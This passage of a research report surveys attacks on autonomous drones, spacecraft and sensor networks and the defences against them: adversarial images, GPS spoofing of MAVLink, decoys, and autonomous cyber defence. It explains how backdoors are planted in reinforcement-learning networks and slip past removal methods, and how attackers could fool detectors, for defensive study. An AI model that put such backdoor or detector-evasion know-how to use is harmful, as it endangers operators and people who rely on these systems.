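This is a white-box attack, because calculating the gradient requires the network's weights. The attacker also needs the drone's current depth image and a way to replace several images in a row, each before the network reads it. Someone with that much access could probably do damage more simply, for example by changing the drone's motor commands. The study is therefore better evidence that the network is fragile than that an adversary would choose this method.

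The Korean study *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* also expresses doubt that anyone could make such precise changes to so many pixels outside a simulator. Physical attacks on a camera or lidar are less precise, and many are less effective outdoors. Hickling and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and acknowledge that the attack would be more complicated to create in the real world.

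The Korean researchers found that the distance and direction of the goal were an easier target in the same kind of network. The network receives these two numbers separately from the depth image, at a late stage in its calculation, so they strongly influence its decisions. Both depend on the drone's estimated position. In simulation, false positions that changed slowly enough to pass the autopilot's check made a drone fly into an obstacle it would otherwise have avoided, even when the goal was off to one side of the obstacle. The researchers simulated the autopilot and the learned pilot separately, so they did not show the complete attack on one system.

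City's detectors are probably poorly suited to this attack. They were built for an attack that alters only the depth image, so they discard the Shapley values for distance and bearing.

Another limitation is that the researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of attack. City's 91% is a result against an attacker who ignores the detector. One who knew about it could look for changes that mislead the steering network but leave the explanation looking normal. *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* warns that detectors trained on a ready-made set of altered inputs have proved less robust than their first results suggested. In a different field, Huang and others designed attacks that fooled LSTM detectors of malicious network traffic more than 90% of the time.

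### City's spacecraft studies

Aouf's group next applied the idea to spacecraft, this time also using real photographs. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a spacecraft that uses a camera to approach a satellite. A neural network estimated the satellite's relative position and orientation from each picture, with average errors of 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees in simulation. The European Space Agency funded the work.

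The spacecraft started 60 metres from the satellite and had to stop 10 metres away. As with the drone, longer attacks did more harm. At one fairly low strength, five altered pictures in a row did not make the spacecraft miss its stopping point, even if the attack began at 10 metres. Ten in a row made it miss if the attack began at 20 metres or closer, and twenty did so from as far away as 50 metres. The spacecraft was more vulnerable close to the target, probably because it had less time to recover, whereas the drone's network had become immune at very close range. However, attacks at twice that strength succeeded less often. The weakest attacks never made the spacecraft miss.

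The detector again used Shapley values and an LSTM, but it examined one picture at a time. The pose network produces nine numbers for each picture, three for position and six for orientation, and the LSTM processed the explanations of these numbers in sequence. City's own account, Quadir's *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, instead describes the LSTM as comparing successive images. The difference matters because a detector that needs only one picture could in principle react to the first altered one.

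It was right for 99.21% of simulated pictures. For the second test, the group built a one-ninth-scale model of the satellite and photographed it with a camera on a robot arm. The pictures included sensor noise and different lighting, although the researchers replaced the background with black. The paper reports an average accuracy of 96.29% on these pictures, with 90.44% for the weakest alterations.

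This is better evidence than the drone study's, because the detector had learned only from computer-generated images and still worked on photographs. But the researchers altered the photographs by computer, so the test does not show that anyone could produce the same alterations in front of a camera.

The base-rate problem also remains, since most alarms could be false if attacks were rare. In both tests, an attack had a 20% chance of starting at any normal picture and then continued for several more, so more than half of the pictures were altered. If an adversary altered only one picture in 1,000, and accuracy was the same for normal and altered pictures, about 11% of alarms would be real at 99.21% accuracy and 2.5% at 96.29%.

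Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, returned to a network that learns to steer, this time for a simulated landing on Mars. The lander's camera images of the ground were only 24 by 24 pixels. The network condensed them into 16 numbers, so the detector had fewer values to explain than the drone's 48. This should make detection faster, but the tests were again limited to digital attacks.

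The group has also used Shapley values for their original purpose of helping people understand a network. *DetDSHAP* (Hogan and Aouf, 2025) applies them to software that recognises objects from a drone. An engineer could use the values to find out whether the software recognises a vehicle by its shape or by the road beneath it.

### Continuing to fly under attack

After an alarm, City's drone can stop, but it cannot work out what it should have done. Hickling and colleagues identify this as a problem for future research. A possible solution already existed for simpler tasks. Wang and Aouf report that Lin and others trained software to predict the next picture from earlier pictures and the actions taken. If the real picture led to a very different choice of action from the predicted one, the system treated the real picture as altered and acted on the prediction instead. It detected between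 60% and 100% of attacks, depending on their type. Predictions become less reliable the longer the system relies on them, so this method would work better against short attacks than long ones.

Another approach is to make the steering network harder to mislead. Panda and colleagues at Cranfield used gradient-based alterations to train drones to resist attacks. Quadir reports that City's spacecraft team is also trying to strengthen its networks, because it mainly aims to reduce the effect of attacks, not just detect them. Neither approach would necessarily remove a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants in a network during training.

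*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a way to correct a drone's commands during flight, but for a different attack. The attacker leaves the sensor data alone and changes the steering network's commands before they reach the motors. A small network called a monitor sits between the steering network and the motors and repairs the commands.

The researchers trained it in two stages. First, a "teacher" version learned to repair commands using information a real drone would not have, such as which command the attacker had changed and for how long. A "student" version then learned to make the same corrections using only the drone's recent movements and commands. For instance, if the drone rolls left after a command to fly straight, the student can infer that something is changing the roll command.

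They compared the system with an ordinary learned controller and with ARMOR, a controller trained to withstand false sensor data:

| Controller | Missions completed with one command altered, % | Missions completed with all four altered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned controller | 40 | 0 |
| ARMOR | 50 | 0 |
| ASGARD | 95 | 67 |

ASGARD did not crash when the attacker altered a single command, while the ordinary controller crashed in 47% of missions and ARMOR in 36%. ARMOR's poor results show that training against false sensor data gives little protection against attacks on other parts of the system.

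ASGARD also avoids the worst effect of false alarms, because it corrects the drone at every step and never has to decide whether to stop. A mistaken correction on a normal step can still push the drone off course, but if the correction is small, the drone can recover at the next step. But ASGARD would not solve the problem City left open. It relies on true sensor data to work out what the drone is doing, and Salehi and Pattabiraman exclude attacks on sensors. If an altered depth image makes the network choose a wrong turn, the monitor receives the network's command unaltered.

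Researchers working on self-driving cars face the same problem with cameras. *AD2* (2026) describes a fast attack detector for a car that steers by camera in a closed loop, where each steering decision changes what the camera records next, as in City's test of whole flights. Testing a detector on separate pictures cannot show whether it reacts in time to prevent a crash.

Hickling and colleagues found it difficult to compare their detectors with others because researchers used different tasks and measures of success. City now leads RAID, a NATO-funded project that plans to produce shared test data and field-tested prototypes. The University of Wollongong's *NATO funds UOW research to protect drones against cyber attacks* gives a budget of $1.8 million and lists universities in Finland, Spain and Australia as partners. RAID covers groups of drones and a wider range of threats than the 2022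 study, including spoofing, jamming and tampering with training data. It aims to combine attack detection with sensor fusion and encryption so that a drone does not depend on a single detector.

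## Dstl's competition on detecting deception of sensor networks

An opponent can mislead a group of drones without interfering with their sensors, radio links or software. If someone puts an inflatable tank in a field, a working camera accurately photographs something that looks like a tank. Software that combines reports from several drones and ground sensors may then add a tank to its map, misleading everyone who relies on it.

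Human analysts still do much of the work of deciding where sensors should look and interpreting what they detect. A good analyst might suspect that a tank is a decoy if it has left no tracks in the mud. The armed forces want software to do more of this work. DASA's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025), the brief for a competition on behalf of Dstl, describes the current software as "largely built for benign environments". In civilian air traffic control, for example, most pilots want the controllers to know where they are, whereas military targets hide, pretend to be something else or alter their surroundings.

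The Ministry of Defence has also committed more than £1 billion to a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, which will connect sensors to commanders and weapons. A decoy that appeared on a shared map as a real target could then cause forces to fire at it, as well as distract them.

### Hiding real objects and showing false ones

Dstl's slides in DASA's *Autonomous sensor management and sensor counter deception Q&A Webinar* (2023) use a classification that Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, published in 1982. The examples here are invented:

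| Purpose | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the real | Masking | A net makes a vehicle blend into a wood |
| Hide the real | Repackaging | A missile launcher looks like a civilian lorry |
| Hide the real | Dazzling | Many false radar echoes surround the true one |
| Show the false | Mimicking | A van transmits like a headquarters |
| Show the false | Inventing | An inflatable tank stands in an empty field |
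| Show the false | Decoying | A noisy convoy draws attention away from another road |

According to Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, a convincing decoy has to reproduce the visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures of the real object. This is expensive, so many decoys probably get at least one signature wrong. A misleading pattern alone may fool a single camera, so a sensor network has an advantage, but only if its software checks for these flaws.

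### How a perfect imitation cancels the evidence

Suppose that a radar and a camera have both detected an object. Beforehand, it was equally likely to be a military vehicle or something harmless, such as a farm trailer. The radar echo is five times likelier to come from a military vehicle than from a trailer, and the camera image is four times likelier. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the software can multiply these ratios:

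odds afterwards = odds beforehand × radar ratio × camera ratio = 1 × 5 × 4 = 20

Odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 20/21, or 95%.

This calculation ignores decoys. Suppose the object is equally likely to be a real vehicle or a decoy that imitates one perfectly on both radar and camera. Each observation is as likely from the decoy as from the vehicle, so both ratios are 1 and the probability that the object is a vehicle stays at 50%. More pictures from the same camera would not change it. The d² test for readings that differ too much from a prediction would not change it either, because the radar and the camera agree.

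An infrared sensor could distinguish a decoy from a real vehicle if the decoy has no source of heat. Suppose the sensor detects no heat from 90% of decoys and from 10% of real vehicles, mostly those whose engines have been off for a while. Detecting no heat is then nine times as likely with a decoy as with a real vehicle. The odds of a real vehicle fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If the sensor does detect heat, the probability rises to 90%.

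### Choosing the next observation

Sensor management means deciding what each sensor should do next, such as where to point or where to fly. A common rule, which the textbook chapter *Information Theoretic Approaches* (2008) explains, is to choose the observation that should reduce uncertainty the most. For a question with two possible answers, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

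where p is the probability of one answer. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. In the example, an infrared observation leaves p at either 10% or 90%. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

The software can compare this with other options. Suppose that a real vehicle has a 30% chance of driving off within the next hour, and that the decoy cannot move:

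| Next observation | Probability of a real vehicle afterwards | Expected gain, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Another radar or camera image | 50% | 0 |
| Watching for an hour | 100% if it moves, 41% if it does not | 0.17 |
| Infrared | 90% with heat, 10% without | 0.53 |

Software that doesn't account for decoys would tend to send the infrared sensor to look at something else, because it already puts the probability of a vehicle at 95%, which leaves only 0.28 bits of uncertainty. The model used to choose observations therefore has to include the possibility of deception, since a check added afterwards may never receive the evidence it needs.

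Jones, García-Fernández and Blackman (2024), in *Non-myopic GOSPA-driven Gaussian Bernoulli Sensor Management*, object that it is unclear what an information gain measured in bits achieves in practical tracking. Their method instead chooses actions that should minimise a combined error from inaccurate positions, missed targets and false targets.

It also plans several steps ahead. If the infrared drone needs two steps to get into position, the first step alone brings no benefit, so software that plans only one step ahead has no reason to move it. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Three sensors with ten possible actions each have 1,000 joint actions at each step, which gives 10¹⁵ possible five-step plans.

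Monte Carlo tree search makes this manageable by examining only a small share of the plans. Stone Soup's *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Autonomous Source Term Estimation* explains that the search repeats four stages until it runs out of computing time. It selects a promising partial plan, adds an action, simulates what might follow and uses the result to update its scores. In *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering*, Jones and García-Fernández (2025) extended this approach to choose actions jointly for several sensors.

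### Testing methods with Stone Soup

Dstl compares such methods using Stone Soup, an open-source software library that it designed with Canada's defence research agency. Its slides call the library a "'snake oil' filter for algorithm claims". Researchers contribute interchangeable components, so they can replace one tracking method without changing the rest of the system. *Stone Soup* (2025) dates the first public version to 2017.

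Simulation software records the true position of every object and can score the map against those positions. Dstl suggested measures like these for the competition. A "track" is the series of positions that the software assigns to one supposed object.

| Measure | Definition | Deception likely to worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects on the map | Camouflage |
| Spuriousness | Share of tracks that match no real object | Decoys |
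| Ambiguity | Tracks per tracked object, ideally 1 | False echoes beside a real vehicle |
| Continuity | Longest unbroken track, as a share of the object's time present | Repeated hiding |
| Correctness | Difference between estimated and true position or speed | False positions |

The scores show what kind of harm a deception does, which a single accuracy figure would not. *Novel Fusion Approaches to Mitigate Deception* (2021) records part of Dstl's earlier preparation for this, a £151,000 contract with Roke Manor Research, a British engineering company, to add sensors and measures of deception to Stone Soup. Stone Soup is a research library, though, and a simulation tests only the deceptions that someone has thought to include.

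### Phase 1: two separate problems

The competition, DASA's *Autonomous sensor management and sensor counter deception* (2023), offered £800,000 for six to twelve projects of up to a year each. It set two challenges. One was to choose the sensors' actions automatically and demonstrate this in simulation. The other was to detect deception, reduce its effect and measure the damage to the map.

A project could meet the first challenge without dealing with decoys and the second without moving a sensor. This made early research easier, but it left out the step that resolves the decoy example, in which suspected deception prompts the software to check for heat.

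DASA has not named the companies it funded. DASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) does list eight topics. Four were about managing sensors:

- planning their paths at several levels of detail
- Monte Carlo tree search
- a Stone Soup plug-in for reinforcement learning
- groups of sensors that learn to search together

The others dealt with deception:

- recognising deceptive behaviour by machine learning
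- detecting camouflage from the light it reflects
- working out what an uncrewed aircraft intends to do
- training a sensor manager to discover an adversary's intentions

*Tackling deceptive targets through autonomous systems* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes work the company did for DASA that closely resembles the last of these topics. It presents SENTINEL, a system for following someone who is trying to disguise where they are going. The system starts with a short list of possible destinations on a street map. An LSTM network estimates which one the target is heading for, and the system predicts a likely route to each. Reinforcement learning then trains it to move the sensors to where they can best distinguish between the routes.

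SENTINEL also updates its probabilities when a sensor detects nothing. Suppose a target is equally likely to take either of two routes, and a sensor watching one of them would detect a target there 80% of the time. If the sensor detects nothing, the probability that the target took that route falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

The system treats a difference between the predicted and actual routes as a sign of deception. But people also leave the expected route when they are lost or want to avoid traffic, so the false-alarm rate is important. Frazer-Nash gives no false-alarm rate or accuracy figure, and its example uses tracks generated from a map.

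Progress in Phase 1 is also hard to judge from the official documents. They use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment proven in use. The 2023 brief set level 3 as the expected result. DASA later said that projects had gone from level 2 to level 4, but it did not publish the test results behind that statement.

### Phase 2: a demonstration by the end of 2027

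Phase 2 combines the two challenges and offers a total of £1 million for up to two projects. The projects must start at TRL 4 and reach TRL 6, a demonstration in a relevant environment, by 31 December 2027. The Digital Targeting Web is due the same year, so its first version will probably not include the results.

Proposals were due on 10 February 2026, eight days after DASA closed. Bidders were to hear the outcome on 5 May, but the winners' names are not public. The official list of contracts, DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017), covers awards only up to September 2025.

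The projects should preferably connect to other equipment through SAPIENT, a standard Dstl developed for sensor networks. Each sensor makes simple decisions itself and sends its detections in a common format to a central program, which combines them and assigns new tasks. An infrared camera from one company can then respond to a detection by another company's radar. Dstl's *Sensing* reports that the Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone technology and that NATO evaluated it at an exercise in the Netherlands in 2021. The common format makes it easier to compare different kinds of sensor, but a sensor fooled by a decoy can still send a correctly formatted report.

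DASA ruled that Stone Soup alone does not count as a relevant environment, so projects need real sensors, detailed simulations of them, or both. It encouraged projects to hold the demonstration at a NATO event in 2027, although it could not guarantee that sensors would be available there. A surveillance experiment at a 2025 event in the same series used a video-game engine to simulate sensors and their false alarms.

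A project could therefore reach TRL 6 with many of its sensors simulated. How much this would prove depends on who designs the deception. Developers who write their own decoys know the gaps, but an independent team might find a trick they had missed. When a bidder asked what evidence would be most persuasive, DASA accepted such "red-teaming" as valid, alongside measurements and trials of set scenarios, but did not require it.

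The British Army has had its own competition for new ways to deceive an enemy. Innovate UK KTN's *DASA competition* lists visual, infrared, acoustic and radar concealment among its aims, and DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* (2025) puts the funding at £852,000, slightly more than the maximum for Phase 1. Testing the winners of one competition against those of the other would be an obvious experiment, but neither brief includes it.

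### The Edinburgh and Leonardo project

The University of Edinburgh (2025) describes a doctoral project with the defence company Leonardo on how an autonomous system can tell when its data is lost, corrupted or falsified, and what it should do next. James Hopgood of Edinburgh supervises it with Yoann Altmann of Heriot-Watt University. The project starts with tracking and navigation, where disruptions can include GPS spoofing and jammed data links. Its premise is that experienced people can often sense when a system is going wrong and compensate, but designers have to build this ability into an autonomous system.

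These faults need different responses. If jamming blocks a sensor's reports, their absence is not evidence about whether a target is there, so in the example of the two routes the probability should stay at 50% instead of falling to 17%. Corrupted data may still be useful if the software gives it less weight, but falsified data may contain no sign that it should be given less weight.

The university has not published any results from the project. The research could help the competition because a shared map may contain all of these faults at once, and software that treats a broken link as an empty road will send its sensors to the wrong place.

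### Unforeseen deception

The infrared test works only while its assumptions about decoys are true. If the opponent puts a heater in every decoy, finding heat should leave the probability of a real vehicle at 50%, but the software will still raise it to 90%. Allowing for decoys the software has not yet encountered can partly reduce this error. If it assumes a 30% chance that a decoy has a heater and so shows heat as often as a real vehicle, the chance of heat from a decoy becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. Finding heat then raises the probability of a real vehicle only to 73%.

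*Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) found a similar problem with jammers that make a target appear at the wrong distance. When the false distances were far from those the designers had assumed, a detector with fixed assumptions at one point put the probability of deception below 20% while the jammer was active. A version that adapted its assumptions detected the deception reliably. Both versions tracked the target's position about equally well, so good tracking did not show that the software had detected the jammer. The adaptive version was still designed to look for a known kind of deception, and a new type of decoy may not fit that design.

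### Sensors with a shared weakness

Adding sensors helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three cameras each give evidence of 4 to 1 and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three use the same recognition software and always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Software that multiplies the ratios in this case will greatly overstate the odds.

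Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, consider an attacker who has compromised several of a drone's sensors at once. Their software calculates the range of readings possible without an attack and the range possible under each suspected attack. Where these ranges overlap, a reading may fit more than one, so the drone makes small extra manoeuvres to move them apart. Once they no longer overlap, a reading can reveal which sensors are compromised.

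This resembles choosing the infrared observation, except that the drone changes its own movement to get better evidence. The method worked in simulations of false satellite and lidar data. However, it needs some sensors the attacker has not reached, and a network whose sensors all share a weakness may have none.

Keeping a sensor secret is another way to prevent an opponent from imitating everything. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) studied this idea mathematically, for an opponent who jams sensors. A hidden sensor could sometimes make a possible success practically certain, but it could not help when success was already impossible. However, the system had to reveal the sensor to benefit from it.

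### Too much suspicion

Software that discards every doubtful report can do as much harm as software that believes them all. Suppose that an area contains ten real vehicles and ten decoys, and that the software removes anything without a heat signature:

| Situation | Real vehicles on the map | Decoys on the map | Completeness, % | Spuriousness, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts everything | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
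| It removes cold objects; most engines are warm | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| It removes cold objects; most engines have been off all night | 2 | 1 | 20 | 33 |

The rule works well until the vehicles cool down. An opponent who knew this could leave real vehicles cold among obvious decoys so that the software would remove the real vehicles from the map.

The starting odds matter too. If 19 out of every 20 objects are real, a missing heat signature changes the odds from 19:1 to 19:9, and the object is still 68% likely to be a real vehicle. Software that always started from even odds would put the likelihood at 10%. A few decoys, or just a rumour of them, could make such software wrongly dismiss real vehicles. Finabel describes a similar effect on people, who may take longer to decide after decoys have deceived them.

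Keeping a doubtful object on the map with a low probability is safer than deleting it. Suppose the software gives an object a 10% probability of being a real vehicle, and a drone later finds fresh tracks beside it. If such tracks are 27 times more likely with a real vehicle than with a decoy, the probability rises to 75%. If the software has already deleted the object, it may never send a drone to look for tracks.

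## Cyber attack on drones and Dstl's research on automated defence

In a cyber attack, somebody alters the software or commands that a drone obeys, often while its sensors and radio keep working normally. The attacker can get in through the messages that control the drone, the ground station that sends them, a software update, a part from another supplier or a neural network that somebody else trained. Good security closes some of these routes but seldom all, so from 2021 Dstl also funded research into software that could stop an attacker automatically.

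### Signed commands that depend on GPS time

Many drones communicate with their ground stations through MAVLink, a compact format for messages, some of which can change a drone's flight mode, route or settings. Since 2017, MAVLink 2.0 has allowed the sender to sign each message. The sender calculates a short code from the message, the current time and a secret key shared with the drone. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, so an adversary without the key cannot forge a new command.

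The timestamp protects against replay, in which an adversary records a genuine command and sends it again later. The old command still carries a correct code, but its timestamp shows that it is out of date.

This works only if the drone's clock is right, and many drones get the time from GPS. Suppose a drone accepts commands up to ten seconds old. If false signals move its clock an hour ahead, a genuine command looks an hour old and the drone ignores it. A slow clock could make an old command look recent. Both failures can happen without anyone breaking the code.

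In the University of Bristol study *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, Colton, Oracevic and Dilek (2025) demonstrated an attack that manipulates timestamps through GPS and does not need the secret key. They tested it in simulation, then with real hardware connected to a simulator, then in a hardware environment. They call MAVLink 2.0's signature scheme highly vulnerable, outline possible countermeasures and warn that other systems synchronised by GPS may have the same weakness.

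One general remedy for this kind of weakness is to limit how far GPS can move the clock during a flight. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, so a sudden change of an hour cannot be genuine. A spoofer could still shift the time slowly. Some other protocols avoid the need for a clock by numbering their messages and rejecting any number already received, but both sides must then keep the count when they restart.

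### Checking whether a command makes sense

Signing commands does not protect a drone if malware infects its ground station, because the station will correctly sign the intruder's commands. The drone can look for commands that do not fit what it is doing, as Tufekci and Tunc (2026) propose in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*.

The researchers divide a flight into states, such as idle, armed, taking off, on a mission and landing, and list which events can lead from one to another. A command to take off makes sense when the drone is armed on the ground but not halfway through a delivery. An LSTM network analyses the sequence of commands and sensor readings. It runs on the drone's second computer, which handles tasks too demanding for the flight controller. To train the network, the researchers attacked a home-built drone and labelled the resulting data.

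The detector identified spoofed GPS, altered or replayed commands, and floods of false messages with 98% accuracy. It ran on the drone, so it did not depend on a ground station that might be infected. But, as with City's detectors, most of its alarms could be false if attacks were rare.

After an alarm, the software discards the suspicious command and can order the drone to land or return to base. A false alarm could make the software discard an urgent command from the operator.

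### Updates and parts from other suppliers

Updates repair known flaws, but they also give outsiders a way to change the software. Manufacturers can sign their updates so that a drone rejects those from anyone else. Signing doesn't help if the harmful code comes from inside the company. Tufekci and Tunc cite a case in which a contractor put a "time bomb" in the firmware of drone pilots' goggles, which made the goggles fail on a chosen date.

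Delaying updates is also risky. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) notes that fixes for newly discovered flaws often take at least several weeks to reach an operating system. It adds that malware in a single component can compromise a securely designed drone.

The chips are especially hard to inspect. A modern "system on a chip" combines processors, memory and radio circuits, and its manufacturer may license some of these designs from other companies. Dstl funded two studies of the problem in its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*. BAE Systems looked for ways to detect malicious changes to hardware and firmware. Cambridge Consultants studied how to keep an inventory of the licensed designs in a chip and reduce the risks from each. An inventory helps an owner identify which drones contain a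 part with a known flaw, but it cannot reveal undiscovered flaws.

### Backdoors in trained models

A neural network can also arrive with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. During reinforcement learning, an attacker might arrange for the network to earn a high reward for a harmful action whenever the trigger is present. The network then learns two habits:

- without the trigger, choose the normal action
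- with the trigger, choose the attacker's action

A drone with a backdoor might avoid obstacles perfectly until it sees a certain combination of shapes on a roof, and then fly into the next obstacle. City's attack on a learned pilot required calculated changes to the drone's images during the flight. An attacker using a backdoor prepares it beforehand and then only needs to show the drone the trigger.

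Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If it is a combination of 20 independent features, each present in half of all scenes, it occurs in about one scene in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A tester who tried 10,000 random scenes would have about a 1% chance of encountering it.

*Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a Cardiff University thesis part-funded by Airbus, shows that attackers can plant backdoors without the control of the whole training process that much earlier research assumed they had. One of its attacks corrupts the store of recent experience the network learns from. Another changes the numbers in a finished network before delivery and needs no training data. A third alters them in the computer's memory while the network is in use, so careful training offers no protection against it. In tests, the attacks evaded leading methods of removing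 backdoors, and the networks still performed well when the trigger was absent.

Vyas also developed a detector, Neural Watchdog, which monitors the activity of the network's internal units. A trigger made of ordinary objects may look harmless but still produce an unusual pattern inside the network. A harmless but unfamiliar scene might also produce one. The experiments, which used Atari video games and a set of simple grid puzzles called MiniGrid, show that the attacks are possible, but not how well the detector would protect a drone.

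Vyas proposes extending the defence to software that protects computer networks. This software is often trained by reinforcement learning too, so it could contain its own backdoor. The Alan Turing Institute studied how to reduce that risk as part of ARCD.

### The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme

ARCD ran from 2021 to March 2025. It aimed to develop military equipment that could defend and repair itself during a cyber attack. Its stated ambition was "Full Auto" defence. The armed forces cannot put a cyber specialist on every ship, vehicle and drone, and a person may be too slow to stop an automated attack.

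Frazer-Nash managed the development of the defenders under a three-year contract. It placed more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million with companies and universities, including BMT, BAE Systems, BT and Cambridge Consultants. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, led the testing. The Alan Turing Institute set up a research centre to support the development and testing.

Most of the defenders learned by reinforcement because, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024), most large cyber-security datasets record how to detect attacks rather than how best to respond. At each step, a defender receives alerts about a simulated network and chooses an action, such as isolating a computer so that malware cannot spread, removing the malware, or restoring the computer to working order. It earns rewards for keeping the network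 or the mission going.

A common training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which prevents the network from changing its behaviour too much after a few lucky results. It maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

averaged over many actions. A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. "Clip" keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and isolating a computer worked better than expected, raising its probability from 10% to 12% improves the score, but raising it further brings no extra benefit in that round of training.

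The simulators differed in realism. CybORG and PrimAITE represent a network in simplified form, so a defender can practise millions of steps. Imaginary Yak and PalisAIDE use virtual computers, which are slower but behave more like real ones.

### Results in simulation

In an early test in PrimAITE, a defender trained with PPO competed against a set of rules that the researchers had written with an expert of more than ten years' experience. The trained defender earned a higher average reward in only about half of the cases. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2023) describes this as a machine "outperforming a human expert", although the defender competed against the rules rather than the expert. The defender's clearer advantage was flexibility, as it coped with a mistake in the network's configuration that the rules had missed and quickly learned to use new defensive actions, whereas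 rewriting the rules would have taken too much work.

BMT simulated the system that controls a ship's propulsion and cooling water. A single machine-learning defender rarely won, but several working together developed winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they received only 75% of the alerts. In one case, one defender contained the malware and another removed it, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

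Cambridge Consultants worked on a convoy in which a person drives the first lorry and the others follow automatically. Each lorry earns the defenders 5 points if it arrives on time with its cargo, 4 if it arrives late with its cargo and 0 if it never arrives. With four lorries, delivering all the cargo late scores 16 out of 20, while losing one lorry and delivering the rest on time scores 15. This encourages the defenders to accept a delay if it saves a lorry. The defenders did better than ones that acted at random, which is a low standard, and Miles and colleagues do not compare them with a simple set of rules.

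Many defenders were also trained for only a few network layouts. One project trained its defenders on 60 layouts, and they could then defend some of 20 new ones. No trained defender had successfully protected a network of more than about 20 computers, whereas a real one may have thousands. This limit matters less on a single drone, which contains only a few computers, than in the headquarters that controls it.

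### From simulation to ships, robots and drones

Exalens, a London company, tested a defence system called VIRA on physical equipment that included a small wheeled robot, sensors, laptops and servers. VIRA is meant to give "first aid" when no specialist is present, either by acting itself or by recommending an action to an ordinary operator.

During a real cyber attack on the equipment, VIRA blocked particular connections from the affected computers without shutting the computers down. Miles and colleagues judged its actions comparable to those of a human defender. In two of the three examples they describe, VIRA dismissed an alert before blocking the connection. The test shows that a defender trained by machine learning can act on real equipment, but three examples are too few to estimate a success rate.

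Exalens and Frazer-Nash then installed VIRA on an uncrewed aircraft from Dstl's counter-terrorism research. They generated training data using real flight hardware connected to simulators. Frazer-Nash reported that the first field trials showed successful integration, and planned a final demonstration for January 2025 that would bring the system to TRL 6. It did not report which attacks the drone faced or whether it could continue its mission. Successful integration means the software worked with the drone's other systems, but does not show how well it defends them.

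BMT's defenders also moved from simulation to a physical copy of a Royal Navy ship-control system at Dstl's Porton Down site. Dstl wrote software to translate between the defenders and the equipment. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the demonstration a world first for a representative military control system, but does not compare the defenders' performance there with their performance in simulation.

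QinetiQ tested more directly what changes when a defender is used outside its training simulator, by moving the best performer from PrimAITE to the more realistic PalisAIDE. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, the test exposed differences in how the two environments were configured, and more varied training could make defenders more robust. QinetiQ published no scores, so it is unclear how much the defender's performance dropped.

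### CAGE Challenge 3: defending a network of drones

The clearest published numbers for drones come from the CAGE challenges, an international contest. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supported the challenges through a defence research partnership, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025). Dstl helped to build the simulator. In *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021), it sought programmers to work with Australian and American partners on new actions, automated attackers and defenders, and a visual display.

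The third challenge opened in September 2022. In its scenario, 18 drones provide a communication network for people on the ground after a disaster. Somebody has hidden malware in every drone's firmware at the factory, but the drones are needed too urgently to replace. When the malware activates, it takes control of the drone and may infect neighbouring drones, intercept or block messages, or use up the network's capacity.

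Each healthy drone has its own defender, which can remove an intruder that has not yet gained full control, try to recover a neighbour, or block and unblock traffic. A recovery attempt succeeds 75% of the time but uses some of the network's capacity. The defenders see only part of what is happening, and each can broadcast 16 bits per step to the drones nearby. They do not control where the drones fly.

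At each step, every drone tries to send one message for its users, and the team loses a point for each message that fails or that the malware intercepts. With 18 drones and 500 steps, the worst possible score is −9,000. If the malware captures the whole network at step t, the team loses 18 points for each remaining step, or 18 × (500 − t) in total. A perfect score would be zero, but some drones are out of range of each other, so even a network without malware averages −355.

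Hicks and colleagues, a team led from the Alan Turing Institute, tested several defences over 1,000 games each. The last column here gives the share of the avoidable loss that each defence prevented:

| Defence | Average score | Avoidable loss prevented, % |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −8,292 | 0 |
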